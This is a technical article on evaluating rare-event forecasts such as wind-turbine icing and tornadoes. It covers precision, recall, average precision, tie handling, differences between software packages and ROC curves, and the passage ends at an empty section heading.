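# Evaluating Rare-Event Forecasts with Precision and Recall: Average Precision, Lift and Lead-Time Windows

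## Why accuracy fails for rare events

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what then happened. Its most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of forecasts that turned out correct. Accuracy works reasonably well for events that happen about as often as not, but it fails for rare events. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) follows an older convention that sets the upper limit for rare events at 5% of occasions. Because these events usually do not happen, correct forecasts of "nothing" outnumber all other results, and a forecaster can reach a very high accuracy without ever issuing a warning. This problem affects forecasts of tornadoes, power outages, and ice on roads, power lines and wind turbines.

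### Icing and why operators forecast it

Rime ice forms when supercooled water droplets (still liquid below 0 °C) freeze on contact with a cold surface. The droplets come from fog and low cloud over high ground. On a power line, the ice adds uneven weight and makes the cable thicker and rougher, so the wind pulls on it harder. Cables can then swing into each other, current can arc between them, and supports can fail. In *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid*, Bodnar, Rousseau-Rizzi and colleagues (2025) built an icing forecast for the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec. Their main case study is the collapse under rime of a transmission line from the Romaine hydroelectric complex in November 2024.

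Turbine blades collect ice in the same way inside clouds, and also when precipitation lands on blades that are below freezing. The ice disrupts airflow over the blades and reduces the power they produce. Kugler (2019), in *The Added Value of Machine Learning in Forecasting Wind Turbine Icing*, a thesis on a German wind farm, describes how ice also loads the rotor unevenly, which may shorten its life, and breaks off in sheets that can land hundreds of meters away. Stopping the rotor reduces the danger, but the company must then make up the lost power from other plants. Icing losses can affect a whole grid. *Wind Farm Icing Loss Forecast Pertinent to Winter Extremes* (2021) modeled 143 wind farms in Texas during the cold spell of February 2021, when the state had rolling blackouts. At times the modeled output fell below half of what the same winds would have produced without ice.

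A warning some hours ahead gives the operator time to send a de-icing crew, switch on blade heating or line up reserve power. If no ice forms, the crew has made a wasted trip, or a turbine has stood still in good wind. Ye and Ezzat (2024) stress in *Icing Detection and Prediction for Wind Turbines Using Multivariate Sensor Data* that too many false alarms also reduce the operator's trust in the system. An event that nobody forecast means lost output at best and a fallen line at worst. As an illustration, Bodnar and colleagues use a cost of $50,000 for sending a ground crew and $400,000 for an icing event the operator hasn't prepared for.

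### The four-cell table

Scoring starts from a yes/no event, such as "rime formed at this station during this hour". Most modern forecasts give a probability of that event. To act on a forecast, the operator picks an alert threshold, say 30%, and treats probabilities at or above it as "yes" and lower ones as "no". Each case then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the forecast was "yes" or "no" and whether the event happened.

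| | Event happened | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **"Yes" forecast** | hit (*a*) | false alarm (*b*) |
| **"No" forecast** | miss (*c*) | correct negative (*d*) |

In machine learning, the same cells are called true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative. The usual measures are calculated from these four counts and the total number of cases, *n*.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Names in meteorology |
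|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | (*a* + *c*) / *n* | How often did the event occur? | climatological probability |
| Accuracy | (*a* + *d*) / *n* | What share of all forecasts was correct? | proportion correct, percent correct |
| Precision | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | What share of "yes" forecasts came true? | success ratio |
| Recall | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | What share of events had a "yes" forecast? | probability of detection, hit rate |
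| False positive rate | *b* / (*b* + *d*) | What share of non-events had a "yes" forecast? | false alarm rate, probability of false detection |

In meteorology, the false alarm *rate* is the false positive rate, whereas the false alarm *ratio* is one minus precision. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, warns against confusing them, and for a rare event they can differ by a factor of 25 or more. "Hit rate" is also ambiguous, because Stephenson uses it for recall, while Ebert and Milne list it among the names for accuracy. Glahn (2004) thought that most atmospheric scientists were more familiar with "probability of detection" than with "hit rate". Since a reported hit rate of 97% could be either recall or accuracy, readers need the formula to interpret it.

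### Finley's tornado forecasts

The standard example is the set of experimental tornado forecasts made from March to May 1884 by Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the country's weather service. Twice a day he marked each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains as favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the 2,803 forecasts into one table: 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives.

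Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which comes to (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%, over the three months. But tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, a base rate of 1.8%. Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right in the other 2,752 cases and scored 98.2%.

The remaining measures are more useful. Precision is 28 / 100, so 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts came true. Recall is 28 / 51, or 55%. The false positive rate is only 2.6%, even though 72% of his warnings were false alarms, because it divides the 72 false alarms by the 2,752 cases without a reported tornado rather than by the 100 warnings. Finley forecast almost twice as many tornadoes as people reported. Stephenson attributes most of the excess to the thin network of observers, and some of the 72 false alarms may well have been tornadoes that nobody saw.

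Replacing all of Finley's forecasts with "no" raises the accuracy to 98.2% because his 72 false alarms become correct negatives and only his 28 hits become misses, a net gain of 44 correct forecasts. In general, a set of forecasts is more accurate than "never" only if it has more hits than false alarms, meaning its precision exceeds 50%. One part of Finley's record, his eight-hour forecasts for May, meets this condition. These forecasts had 8 hits and 2 false alarms, and their accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for "never".

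A precision of 28% still shows skill. If Finley had assigned his 100 tornado forecasts at random among the 2,803 cases, he could have expected about 1.8 hits (100 × 51 / 2,803). He had 28, about 15 times as many, as Ebert and Milne note. Yet accuracy ranks his forecasts below those of someone who knows nothing about tornadoes and always predicts that there won't be one.

### The replies to Finley

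Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, replied in the same journal within two months. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints his opening paragraphs, which are courteous about Finley's work but criticize his arithmetic. Gilbert wrote that Finley's mistake was to count forecasts of occurrence and of non-occurrence as if they were equally difficult. He said anyone could match or beat Finley's figures "without any study of the meteorological record" by predicting no tornadoes anywhere. Gilbert added that this would give a higher score in every period Finley had published, which is true of each month as a whole but not of the eight-hour forecasts for May.

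Gilbert's first remedy was to leave the correct negatives out. He divided the hits by all cases in which a tornado was either forecast or observed:

critical success index = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

For Finley this gives 28 / 123, or 0.228, and a forecast of "never" scores zero. Gilbert called it the ratio of verification. According to Murphy, later meteorologists reinvented it twice, as the threat score in 1949 and as the critical success index in 1975. Gilbert was not satisfied with it because its value depends on how common the event is. His second measure subtracts the 1.8 hits expected by chance from both the numerator and the denominator, which lowers Finley's score to 0.216.

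Other proposals soon followed. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce suggested recall minus the false positive rate, which is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523 for Finley and zero for anyone who always gives the same forecast. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle at first multiplied Peirce's difference by a second difference, the tornado frequency after a "yes" forecast minus the frequency after a "no", to get 0.142. The same 2,803 forecasts thus scored 0.97, 0.52, 0.23, 0.22 or 0.14, depending on the measure. The German climatologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that any single number was enough and preferred to report what followed each kind of forecast. A tornado occurred 28% of the time after Finley forecast "tornado" and 0.9% of the time after he forecast "no tornado".

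The dispute has not been fully settled. Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's score is the only one in the literature that suits rare and severe events, and they object to the critical success index and to measures built on precision. They object partly because these measures make no correction for chance, so the same value can mean good forecasting in one data set and bad forecasting in another. They also argue that because forecasters try to fit forecasts to the weather, a score should take the events as its standard and measure how many were forecast, whereas precision measures how many forecasts came true.

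The first objection is serious, and it is a reason to report the base rate next to any precision figure. The second matters less to an operator than to someone judging forecasting skill. A utility that sends out a crew after every alert wants to know what share of those crews will find ice, and precision measures this. Peirce's score can also penalize false alarms too lightly where alerts are expensive. Finley's 72 false alarms lower his score by less than three points out of a hundred, because they are divided by 2,752 non-events.

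### The "never" forecast and the easy negatives

Gilbert's point holds for any event. If the event occurs in a share π of cases, always forecasting "no" is correct in the rest, so its accuracy is 1 − π. Its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because it makes no "yes" forecasts. In Kugler's extreme example, the event has a probability of 0.1%, so a model that has learned nothing can be right 99.9% of the time by always forecasting "no".

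Rime formed in 3.68% of hours at the 14 high-altitude stations that Bodnar and colleagues used. Forecasting "never" is therefore right 96.3% of the time, almost exactly Finley's figure, but it misses all of the roughly 320 hours of icing a station has each year. For icing at wind farms, the same team gives a base rate of 13%, which lowers the accuracy of "never" to 87%. Accuracy becomes even less misleading as the event becomes more common.

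Accuracy is misleading for rare events because it counts correct negatives (*d*, the fourth cell of the table), which are plentiful and mostly take no skill. Rime needs a surface below freezing, so a forecaster in Quebec can correctly forecast "no ice" every day in July. Suppose Finley had issued another 2,803 forecasts of "no tornado" during a quiet season, all of them correct. His accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 98.3%, and his false positive rate would have halved to 1.3%. Precision, recall and the critical success index would not have changed, because none of them uses *d*.

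Some correct negatives take skill. H. Allen Hazen, another early critic, argued in *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887) that on perhaps 50 days a year tornadoes were very likely somewhere. It takes knowledge to say which districts will escape on such a day, and he thought the forecaster deserved credit for it. Measures that ignore *d* leave out these correct negatives along with the easy ones. The same problem arises with icing on a cold, foggy night, when one ridge ices over and the next stays clear. One answer is to exclude the cases that nobody could get wrong, such as the summer months, before computing any measure. This raises the base rate, and anyone reporting the results has to say so.

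A more recent example shows how much the choice of cases matters. Ye and Ezzat trained a model to detect ice on a turbine from its sensor readings, using a synthetic data set that covers one year in ten-minute steps. Ice was present in 1,691 records, about 3.2% of the year. For their test they kept 507 icing records and drew three times as many without ice, which raised the base rate to 25%. On this test set the model had an accuracy of 96.1%, a recall of 97% and a precision of 88.5%. Always predicting no ice would have been 75% accurate, so the result is good.

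Over the full year, however, "never" would score 96.8%. To see what would happen to the model there, one can use an identity that Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, set out:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

The model raised 64 false alarms in 1,521 ice-free records, a false positive rate of 4.2%. If that rate and the recall carried over to the whole year, precision would drop from 88.5% to about 43%, and accuracy would be near 95.8%, a point below the accuracy of always forecasting "never". The detector would be no worse than before, but it would raise many more false alarms because it would face many more ice-free records.

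### When accuracy is a sound measure

Accuracy is a suitable measure even for rare events if a miss and a false alarm cause the same loss. The expected loss per forecast is then (1 − accuracy) times that loss, as Bulgakov and Turchin note, so the most accurate set of forecasts also has the lowest expected loss, whatever the base rate. With equal losses, it makes sense to forecast "yes" only when the event is more likely than not. If the probability of ice never exceeds 50%, always forecasting "no" is the best policy, and accuracy correctly ranks it first.

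Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is wrong for icing. Ebert and Milne compare two sets of forecasts that each contain six errors and have an accuracy of 98.8%. The first has one miss and five false alarms, and the second has five misses and one false alarm. Recall is 83% in the first and 50% in the second, and few people responsible for a power line would consider them equally good. Even Finley's tornado forecasts are better than always forecasting "no tornado" if a miss costs more than about 2.6 times as much as a false alarm, ignoring the cost of responding to correct warnings. In Bodnar and colleagues' illustrative prices, a miss costs eight times as much as a false alarm.

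Accuracy also needs a fixed threshold, since it describes one four-cell table and a probability forecast produces a different table at every threshold. Using accuracy to choose the threshold is risky. Ebert and Milne show this with avalanche forecasts based on similar past days, where the forecaster predicts an avalanche if at least *k* of the most similar days had one. As *k* rises, accuracy climbs and then levels off, at 90% or more in Swiss data once *k* reaches four, while recall keeps falling. The gain in accuracy comes entirely from extra correct negatives, and more avalanches are missed. Precision and recall also depend on the threshold, but reporting both makes the trade-off visible. A lower threshold catches more events and usually makes each alert less reliable. A precision-recall curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds.

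## Precision-recall curves and average precision

Drawing a precision-recall curve requires only a list of forecasts sorted by probability and a record of whether the event occurred after each one. Average precision (AP) summarizes the curve as one number.

### Tracing the curve

Suppose an operator has 20 hourly icing forecasts for a turbine, and ice formed in three of those hours, a base rate of 15%. When the operator sorts the forecasts from highest to lowest probability, the icing hours are at ranks 1, 4 and 10. A threshold above the highest probability gives no alerts. Lowering the threshold turns the forecasts into alerts one at a time, and each alert is either a hit or a false alarm. The table shows some of these steps, using invented probabilities because only their order matters.

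| Threshold | Alerts | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 55% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 45% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 20 | 3 | 17 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, because all the earlier hits remain. Each added false alarm lowers precision and each added hit raises it, unless it is already 1, so the curve has a sawtooth shape. Once every hour is an alert, precision equals the base rate, here 0.15. With no alerts, precision is undefined. A perfect forecast would rank the three icing hours first, and its curve would stay at a precision of 1 until recall reached 1.

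Meteorologists use the same plot under the name "performance diagram", after a 2009 paper by Paul Roebber. It usually has precision on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical, while machine-learning plots have them the other way round. The perfect forecast is in the upper right corner of both. Roebber's diagram also shows two other measures, as CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, explains. One is the frequency bias, the number of alerts divided by the number of events. It equals recall divided by precision, so all forecasts with the same bias lie on a straight line through the origin. The other is Gilbert's critical success index (CSI), which also follows from the two coordinates:

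1 / CSI = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1

Finley gave no probabilities, so his tornado forecasts make a single point on this diagram, with a frequency bias of 1.96.

A precision-recall curve can show at which thresholds one forecast is better than another. Flora, Varga and colleagues (2026) predicted tornadoes, large hail and damaging wind two to six hours ahead, using output from the Warn-on-Forecast System, a thunderstorm model of the US National Severe Storms Laboratory. They compared two machine-learning models (a set of decision trees and a neural network) with a simpler baseline that used only the rotation of the simulated storms. All three had similar precision and recall at thresholds of 20–25%, so a user who acts at 20% would gain little from the machine-learning models. Those models did better than the baseline at thresholds of 40–60%. The baseline's probabilities went no higher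 than 50% and the decision trees' no higher than 60%, so only the neural network could produce alerts at a threshold of 75%.

Performance diagrams also need a line at the base rate, which is the expected precision of alerts issued at random, however many are issued. Forecasts with precision at or below that line show no skill. Baldwin, Brooks and Flora (2024), in *Performance Diagrams Based on Skill Scores*, note that published diagrams often leave out this no-skill area. The omission matters most for common events, because random guesses then score fairly high on the chart and look reasonably good.

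### How precision depends on the base rate

The identity that rescaled Ye and Ezzat's ice detector to a full year follows from the four-cell table. Among *n* cases there are π*n* events and (1 − π)*n* non-events. With TPR (true positive rate) for recall and FPR for the false positive rate, there are π*n* × TPR hits and (1 − π)*n* × FPR false alarms. Dividing the hits by all alerts gives precision, and *n* cancels:

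precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The table shows how a forecast with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05 performs on 10,000 cases at four base rates. Two of the base rates are the icing rates that Bodnar and colleagues give for wind farms and for high-altitude stations. The lowest is about half the rate of tornadoes in Finley's data.

| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
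|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 0.94 |
| 13% (wind farms) | 1,040 | 435 | 0.71 |
| 3.68% (high-altitude stations) | 294 | 482 | 0.38 |
| 0.9% | 72 | 496 | 0.13 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes over the last three rows, because nearly all cases are non-events and 5% of them is somewhat under 500 in each row. The number of hits falls in proportion to the number of events. At a base rate of 0.9%, a crew that answers every alert finds ice on about one trip in eight. At a base rate of 50%, the same forecast's alerts would be right 94% of the time.

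Odds make the relation simpler. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the identity becomes

odds of precision = odds of the base rate × TPR / FPR

In this example the last factor, recall divided by the false positive rate, is 16. For half of all alerts to be correct, it must equal (1 − π) / π, which is 26 at a base rate π of 3.68% and 110 at 0.9%. With recall held at 0.8, the false positive rate must therefore fall to 3.1% at the higher base rate and 0.7% at the lower one.

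The same arithmetic converts a published precision to another base rate. Lampert and Gançarski derive the conversion in *The Bane of Skew*. It is equivalent to multiplying the odds of the precision by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. They show how comparing precisions across base rates can mislead, using one algorithm that has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.3 on four data sets. Its precision is 0.21 where 9% of cases are events and 0.97 where 91% are.

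Their conversion holds only if the events and the non-events are of the same kind in both data sets, and weather records often don't meet that condition. At a station with 322 icing hours in a year of 8,760, the forecast from the table produces about 258 hits and 422 false alarms, a precision of 0.38. If we drop the 4,380 hours of the warmer half-year, which had no ice and no alerts, the base rate doubles to 7.4%, and the formula with the old false positive rate gives a precision of 0.56. But the alerts haven't changed, so precision is still 0.38. The false positive rate has risen to 10.4%, because the dropped hours were easy to forecast. The formula is an identity, so it always holds for the rates of the data set at hand, but carrying a false positive rate from one climate or season to another is an assumption that has to be justified.

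### Calculating average precision

Average precision comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines, where relevant documents take the place of icing hours. To calculate it, one goes down the ranked list, notes the precision at each event and takes the mean. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, writes this as a formula. If there are *R* events and the *i*-th of them stands at rank *n*ᵢ, then

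AP = (1 / *R*) × Σ *i* / *n*ᵢ

In the 20-case example the events are at ranks 1, 4 and 10. Precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, so AP = (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.60.

Software documentation usually gives a different formula. In the Python library scikit-learn, the function *average_precision_score* computes AP as the sum of the precision at each threshold, weighted by the increase in recall since the previous threshold. The two formulas give the same result when no two forecasts tie, because each event raises recall by 1/*R* and a non-event does not raise it, so the precision at non-events has zero weight. On a plot, the sum is the area under a staircase with one step per event. Flora and colleagues used this function to compute AP under a meteorological name, the area under the performance diagram curve.

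AP can be read literally as the precision expected when one picks an event at random and lowers the threshold just far enough to catch it. Few operators choose thresholds this way. An AP of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of alerts come true, and no threshold in the example gives a precision of 0.60. Flora and colleagues remark that the area under the precision-recall curve has no agreed interpretation, unlike the area under a ROC curve (recall against the false positive rate).

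AP depends most on the top of the list. If the first icing hour had been at rank 2 instead of rank 1, AP would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.43. Moving the last one from rank 10 to rank 11 would have lowered AP by less than 0.01. This weighting may suit an operator who can send out only a few crews. But a utility that must catch nearly every event is mainly concerned with the position of the lowest-ranked one, which has little effect on AP.

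Because AP is an average of precisions, it also depends on the base rate. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, drew 100 scores for events and 100 for non-events from two overlapping bell curves and obtained an AP of 0.884. They then repeated each non-event score 99 times, which lowered the base rate from 50% to 1% and the AP to 0.354 without changing the distribution of scores within either class.

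A change in base rate can reverse the order of two forecasts. Lampert and Gançarski used the area under the precision-recall curve to compare two filters that detect fissures in an aerial photograph. With 6.67% of pixels belonging to a fissure, the first filter had the larger area, 0.361 against 0.338. It also led when the curves were converted to a base rate of 50%, by 0.826 to 0.777, but at 1% it trailed by 0.109 to 0.131. At any given recall, the filter with fewer false positives has the higher precision whatever the base rate, so the order of the areas can change only if the curves cross, as these two do. When events are very rare, precision is close to zero except where there are almost no false positives, so most of the area comes from the top of the ranking. The lower part counts for more as events become more common. Someone choosing between two icing models should therefore compare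 them at the base rate where the chosen model will run, or check that their curves do not cross.

### Why straight lines between points are wrong

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, showed that joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines gives values no forecaster could achieve. Their example has 20 events and 2,000 non-events. One threshold gives 5 hits and 5 false alarms, and a lower threshold gives 10 hits and 30 false alarms. Moving from the first to the second adds 5 hits and 25 false alarms, or five false alarms for each extra hit.

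A forecaster can get a result between two thresholds by tossing a weighted coin for each case to choose which one to apply. The expected numbers of hits and false alarms then lie on a straight line between their values at the two thresholds, but precision does not, because its denominator, the total number of alarms, also grows.

| Hits | False alarms | Recall | Correct precision | Straight line |
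|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.350 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The area under this stretch of the curve is 0.081 with the correct values and 0.094 with the straight line. AP applies the precision at the right-hand end to the whole stretch, which gives 0.063. This is too low, but on a full ranking without ties the steps are so small that the error hardly matters.

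The error from linear interpolation grows with the distance between the points. Davis and Goadrich describe a data set with 433 events and 56,164 non-events, on which a model has one known point, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.02. The curve ends where recall is 1 and precision is 0.008. Joining these two points with a straight line gives an area under the curve of 0.50, while the correct interpolation gives 0.031.

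### Tied forecasts

Points on a precision-recall curve lie far apart when many forecasts share the same value. This is common in meteorology, where a forecaster may issue probabilities in steps of 10%. Many probabilities are also calculated from an ensemble, a set of parallel runs of a weather model, as the share of runs that produce the event. The storm forecasts of Flora and colleagues start from an ensemble of 18 runs, where this share can take only 19 values, from 0/18 to 18/18.

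Tied cases have to enter the calculation as one block because no threshold separates them. If the forecaster in the 20-case example had rounded the probabilities so that ranks 3 to 6 were all 50%, a threshold of 50% would turn all four into alerts at once. One of these four hours had ice, so after the block there would be two hits among six alerts, a precision of 0.33, and AP would be (1 + 0.33 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.54.

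A program that ignores the tie and keeps the order of the input file can give a different AP. AP is 0.66 if the icing hour comes first among the four tied hours and 0.54 if it comes last. Averaging over all possible orders gives 0.59. If all 20 forecasts are identical and the file lists the icing hours first, the program reports a perfect AP of 1.

Treating ties as a block is right for the operator, who cannot act on half of a group of identical forecasts, but it makes AP sensitive to rounding. When Baygin and colleagues rounded the scores in their 1% data set to seven distinct values, AP fell from 0.354 to 0.230, while the area computed with straight lines rose from 0.353 to 0.412. The two methods therefore differed by a factor of 1.8 on the rounded scores. When one forecast comes in 10% steps and its competitor has many decimals, part of any gap in AP may come from the rounding. Rounding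 both to the same steps is a simple way to check.

### Why software packages give different values

Users of the software mostly don't see these choices. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) examined ten packages that calculate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) and estimated that more than 3,000 published studies had used them. The packages fall into four groups by how they handle tied forecasts. Three packages (scikit-learn, yardstick and PRROC) offer more than one method.

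| Handling of ties | Packages (versions of August 2023) |
|---|---|
| One block, joined by a step (AP) | Weka, TorchEval, scikit-learn, yardstick |
| One block, joined by the correct curve or points on it | PRROC, precrec, TensorFlow, ROCR |
| One block, joined by a straight line | MLeval, and the second method in scikit-learn and yardstick |
| Order of the input file | PerfMeas |

Chen and colleagues ran all ten packages on the same predictions. In one test, which involved recognizing a type of immune cell, the packages produced six different areas under the curve, from 0.416 to 0.684. The classifier gave only a yes or a no for each cell, so its curve had one real point besides the end, and most of the area depended on how the package filled the gaps. Forecasts with many distinct values leave less room for such differences, but the differences can still change rankings. In a contest to predict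 a complication of pregnancy, one of 13 teams came first by three of the calculations, tenth by four and last by seven.

Some packages also start every curve at a precision of 1 and a recall of 0, where precision is undefined. This is a serious error for rare events when the package joins the points with straight lines. A forecast that gives the same probability every hour contains no information, and its curve has only one point, with a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, π. A straight line from the added starting point to this one encloses an area of (1 + π) / 2. That area is 0.575 in the 20-case example, almost as high as the AP of the real forecast, and would be 0.52 at the high-altitude stations, where the base rate is 3.68%.

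The name of a metric does not reliably show how it was calculated. The scikit-learn documentation distinguishes AP from the area found by joining the points with straight lines, which it warns "can be too optimistic". Lightning AI's *Average Precision*, the documentation for another Python package, gives the same step-wise formula for AP but calls it equivalent to the AUPRC. "An AUPRC of 0.41" in a paper may therefore refer to either quantity. Even "average precision" can refer to different calculations, because evaluations of recommender systems often cover only the first *k* items on a list. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, give one version that divides by *k* and another that divides by the smaller of *k* and the number of events. With a cutoff of five, the 20-case example scores 0.30 on the first and 0.50 on the second.

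Chen and colleagues advise against drawing straight lines across ties and ask researchers to name the package, its version and the method. They also suggest reporting results from two methods where possible. This second result is useful for forecasts in coarse steps, because a large gap between the two values shows that the result depends more on the interpolation than on the forecasts.

### The average precision of a useless forecast

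An AP of 0.60 is hard to interpret without knowing the AP of a forecast that carries no information. A constant forecast has an AP equal to the base rate π, because all cases form one tied block and the curve has a single step with precision π. In the 20-case example, this gives an AP of 0.15.

A random ranking has an expected AP above the base rate. Bestgen found that researchers commonly assumed the two were equal, and showed otherwise with an example of five documents, two of them relevant. The ten possible rankings have APs from 0.33 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.593, although the base rate is 0.40. The mean is higher because AP uses precision only at the ranks where events appear, and each event counts as a hit in the precision at its own rank. An event ranked first by luck contributes a precision of 1, while a non-event ranked first only lowers the precision at later events.

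The exact value takes a few steps to derive. Suppose there are *N* cases and *R* events in random order, and one of the events is at rank *n*. The other *R* − 1 events are spread evenly over the other *N* − 1 places, so on average (*n* − 1)(*R* − 1)/(*N* − 1) of them stand higher. Adding the event itself and dividing by *n* gives the expected precision at that rank:

[1 + (*n* − 1)(*R* − 1)/(*N* − 1)] / *n*

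An event is equally likely to be at any rank from 1 to *N*. Averaging the expression over all ranks gives

expected AP = (1/*N*) × [*H*_N + (*R* − 1)(*N* − *H*_N)/(*N* − 1)]

where *H*_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*. This is the full-list case of a theorem that Manzhos and colleagues prove for any cutoff *k*, together with a formula for the variance. Resta (2012), in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*, had already published a closed expression for the full list.

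With 20 cases, *H*_N is 3.598, and a random ranking with three events has an expected AP of 0.27. That is nearly double the base rate of 0.15, which makes the forecast's 0.60 less impressive. Three events can fall among 20 ranks in 1,140 ways, and 44 of these have an AP of 0.60 or more. A random ranking would therefore score at least as high as the forecast about 4% of the time.

Rearranging the formula shows how quickly the excess disappears:

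expected AP = π + (1 − π)(*H*_N − 1)/(*N* − 1)

*H*_N grows only about as fast as the logarithm of *N*, so the second term shrinks as the data set grows. Baygin and colleagues checked the expected value by randomly shuffling their two data sets. The first had 200 cases and a base rate of 50%, and they shuffled it 20,000 times. The second had 10,000 cases and a base rate of 1%, and they shuffled it 2,000 times. The expected AP was 0.512 for the first and 0.011 for the second, in agreement with the formula.

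Bestgen considers the base rate an excellent approximation of a random ranking's expected AP once there are at least 600 cases, because the two then differ by less than 0.01. This threshold is too low for rare events. With six events in 600 cases, the base rate is 0.010 and a random ranking has an expected AP of 0.020, so dividing AP by the base rate to measure skill gives a random ranking a score of 2 instead of 1. The approximation is close for a full year of hourly forecasts at a high-altitude station, where the random AP is 0.038 and the base rate is 0.037, but for a single week with six icing hours the random AP is 0.063 and the base rate is 0.036. Averaging such weekly scores over a winter does not remove the excess, because it occurs in every week.

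## Whether precision-recall curves are better than ROC curves for rare events

Machine learning guides often recommend precision-recall curves over ROC curves for rare events. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, that the area under the ROC curve "can be deceptive under severe class imbalance", that is, when non-events far outnumber events. Several papers since 2024 have rejected this advice.

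### The ROC curve and its area

ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", or "relative operating characteristic" in meteorology. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the alert threshold falls. It starts in the lower left corner, where no case triggers an alert, and ends in the upper right, where every case does. The curve of a perfect forecast passes through the upper left corner. A random ranking follows the diagonal on average, because it picks up events and non-events at the same rate.

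The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random event has a higher forecast than a random non-event, with a tie counted as half. In the 20-case example, the three icing hours and 17 ice-free hours form 51 pairs. The icing hour at rank 1 is above all 17 ice-free hours, the one at rank 4 is above 15, and the one at rank 10 is above 10. The icing hour therefore ranks higher in 42 of the 51 pairs, which gives an area of 0.82. One minus the area is the average share of ice-free hours ranked above an icing hour, here 18%.

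A forecast with no information has an expected ROC area of 0.5 at any base rate. The ROC curve plots the share of events flagged against the share of non-events flagged, so copying every non-event many times does not change it. The same copying sharply lowered AP in Baygin and colleagues' data.

### The case for precision-recall curves

A ROC curve can look almost perfect for a forecast whose alerts are mostly wrong, because the false positive rate divides false alarms by the number of non-events. Davis and Goadrich point out that when non-events are very numerous, a large change in the number of false alarms changes this rate only slightly. But people who respond to alerts notice what share of them are false, and this share can still be high, as it was for Finley's tornado warnings.

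Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example with two sets of 20 cases. The first has 10 events, and the classifier makes 6 hits and 4 false alarms. The second has 5 events, and the classifier makes 3 hits and 6 false alarms. Recall is 0.6 and the false positive rate is 0.4 in both, so they share a point on the ROC plot, but precision is 0.60 in the first and 0.33 in the second. Their complaint is that readers take a low false positive rate as a sign that the alerts are reliable, not that the ROC curve is wrong.

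At the high-altitude stations in Quebec, where the base rate is 3.68%, only a small part of a ROC plot may matter to an operator. At least half of the alerts are correct only if recall is at least 26 times the false positive rate. Recall cannot exceed 1, so all thresholds that meet this condition lie in the leftmost 3.8% of the plot. Most of the area under the curve comes from the remaining 96% of the plot's width, where most alerts are false.

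Models with similar ROC areas can differ widely in average precision (AP), as two medical examples show. Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, reports a ROC area of 0.950 and an AP of 0.595 for detecting a heart condition present in 0.21% of recordings. *Machine learning for Alzheimer's disease progression under extreme class imbalance* reports a ROC area of 0.912 but an AP of only about 0.05, for an outcome with a base rate of 0.5%. The base rate does not explain the gap in AP, because the heart condition is rarer. Altman's model ranked more of its events at the very top of the list, but its AP is uncertain because the test set had only 14 events.

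Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019) found another problem with the ROC area when testing models that predict where a species lives. In *The area under the precision-recall curve as a performance metric*, they simulated species at three levels of rarity. Extending the map beyond the species' range affected the ROC area but not the area under the precision-recall curve, because the added places were easy to rule out and the precision-recall curve does not use correct negatives.

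Summer has the same effect on icing forecasts. Suppose a forecast has a ROC area of 0.80 over the colder half of the year, at a station with 322 icing hours and 4,058 ice-free hours in that period. Adding the 4,380 hours of the warmer half, all ice-free and ranked below every icing hour, raises the area to 0.90 but leaves AP unchanged.

### Two ways of adding non-events

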